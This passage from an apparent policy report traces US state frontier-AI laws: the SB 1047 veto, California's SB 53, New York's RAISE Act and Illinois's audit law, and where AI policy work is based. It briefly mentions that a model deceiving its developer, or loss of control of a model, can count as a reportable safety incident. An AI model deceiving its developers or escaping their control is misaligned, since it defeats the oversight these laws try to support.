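American states regulated technology while Congress debated. California passed a consumer privacy law in 2018, and at least nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws by early 2025, according to *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025). Most of these laws also covered automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Although states didn't call them AI laws, they were therefore regulating some uses of AI before ChatGPT existed.

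States then began to regulate AI directly. In March 2024 Utah required chatbots to disclose that they were AI if a user asked. Two months later Colorado passed a law against discrimination by automated systems, but it has since replaced that law. Legislators in most states introduced AI bills that year, hundreds in all.

States could act partly because one party often controls both the legislature and the governor's office, while a bill in Congress usually needs support from both parties. Even so, Democrats in California, who controlled both, split over the most ambitious frontier AI bill of 2024.

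California had a further advantage because so many of the companies were there. Kohler compares the state's position on AI with its record on the environment and consumer protection, where companies often followed California's rules everywhere instead of making a separate product for one state. The same is likely to happen with AI safety, because anyone can read a safety framework that a company publishes on its website for California.

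### The veto of SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, assess the risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee the system, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

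Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, which students had founded. OpenAI opposed it, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, and so did the industry's trade associations. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for a national approach and told legislators that the federal government was already acting, citing draft guidance that President Biden's executive order had required (CCIA, 2024). President Trump revoked the order five months later.

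Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised ones turned out to be as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, whether or not anyone was using the model for something risky. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which may help explain his caution.

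But Newsom rejected the argument that California should leave the matter to Washington. He wrote that a state law might well be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress", and asked three academics to help the state work out a better law.

### The California report and SB 53

The three were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group published its final report on 17 June 2025. Of its 23 authors, 19 listed Stanford or Berkeley as their affiliation and four listed Carnegie, a Washington think tank that also has a California programme. None listed an AI company. Toner, Brundage and Markus Anderljung of GovAI were among the draft's reviewers, so people from the old circle in San Francisco and Oxford were now advising California's government.

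Bommasani and colleagues recommended laws that produce evidence, but did not endorse any bill. They reasoned that legislators who act early may choose measures that turn out to be useless, while those who wait for proof may act too late. Under their approach, which they called "trust but verify", companies would publish how they manage risks, report serious incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and let outsiders check their claims.

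They supported the last part with history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on smoking, and oil companies' documents described the risks of climate change long before those risks were widely recognized in public debate. Bommasani and colleagues used these cases to show why a government shouldn't rely only on what an industry discloses about itself, and were careful not to accuse AI companies of behaving the same way.

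Wiener's next bill, SB 53, turned much of this into law. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earns over $500 million a year has to publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

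Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. Anthropic supported it, and OpenAI opposed it. Legislators weakened it to answer the opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, so the law relies more on trust than on verification. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

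Legislators also narrowed the "critical safety incidents" that companies have to report, limiting some categories to cases in which someone was harmed. Losing control of a model, for instance, counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer can count without causing harm, but only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The change made a difference within a year, and helps explain why IAPS thought the break-in at Hugging Face probably did not have to be reported.

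Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 does the same. The two differ mainly in how much they require of companies. SB 53 does not set a safety standard, so each company still decides what its safety framework says. Once the company has published the framework, though, the state can fine it for not following it.

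### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, the legislator whom the AI industry's super PAC later opposed, introduced it. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned a company from releasing a model if its own assessment found an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The threshold for critical harm was 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*.

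Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. She thought the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, copies California's requirements for safety frameworks and its definition of catastrophic risk, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. But New York added an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers will have to register with the office and pay its costs.

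The Illinois law, SB 315, restored the audits that California had dropped. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only American AI law that requires an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days of receiving them. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. These rules reduce the conflict of interest that the bond-rating agencies had, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

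The audit is also limited to checking whether a company follows its own framework, said Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill. A company could pass and still release a risky model. Wisor still called the law "a huge step forward," according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). TechNet, a trade association, had the opposite concern, that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without any national standard.

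OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and only five legislators voted against it. Legislators amended the bill to meet concerns from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and Senate Republicans, including some about auditors' qualifications and companies' confidential information. An OpenAI representative told an Illinois committee that the company still preferred federal leadership, but that aligned state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel". This was a considerable change for OpenAI, which had opposed both of Wiener's bills. By 2026 the company had less reason to expect a federal law to replace the states' rules, and complying with three state laws is easier when they are similar.

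| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
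| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, though only about 20% of the population. The legislators have an interest in making their laws sound important, but the laws do seem to be working as a rough national standard, despite the Trump administration's attempts to override them. Ball thinks the laws on frontier models are becoming more alike and that the real patchwork is in other measures, such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy.

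California and Illinois can also let a company follow an equivalent federal rule instead of parts of their own laws, though Illinois will accept one only if it includes independent audits. State and federal lawmakers are borrowing ideas from each other, too. Virginia has told its officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, and members of Congress have proposed that the federal government license such organisations to audit frontier developers.

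Although the states have become important in making AI policy, they have not become major employers of people who study it, and these laws have created few jobs in state capitals. California's Justice Department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its part of SB 53. Most of the research behind the law came from universities and advocacy groups, and companies do much of the work of complying with it.

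### Did the work leave San Francisco?

The evidence points much more to AI policy research growing faster in Washington than to it leaving San Francisco. Most of the newer organisations in the table opened in Washington. But the AI companies have grown enormously since 2016, evaluators and a foreign government have opened offices near them, and academics at Stanford and Berkeley wrote most of the report behind California's law.

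Washington's share of the work could rise sharply even if nobody moved. Suppose the Bay Area had 20 people working on AI policy in 2016 and Washington had 10, and ten years later the Bay Area had 100 and Washington had 400. The Bay Area's share would have fallen from 67% to 20%, even though its workforce had grown fivefold. These numbers are invented, because nobody seems to have published a reliable count.

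A useful count would cover full-time AI policy researchers in the Bay Area and Washington for every year since 2016 and record where each person worked before. It would list company staff, lobbyists and advocates separately, since including them could change which place has more. The work would have moved if the number in the Bay Area had fallen and many of Washington's researchers had come from there, but not if both numbers had grown and Washington had mostly hired people from elsewhere.

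Funding figures would help if they showed where the work is done instead of where the recipient is based. A grant to RAND's headquarters in Santa Monica may pay for analysts near Washington, and one to a San Francisco nonprofit may pay for its lobbyists in the capital. American nonprofits publish their total staff and spending in tax filings, but they don't have to break either figure down by city. The largest funders could ask their grantees for that breakdown and publish it, and the companies could do the same for their own policy teams.
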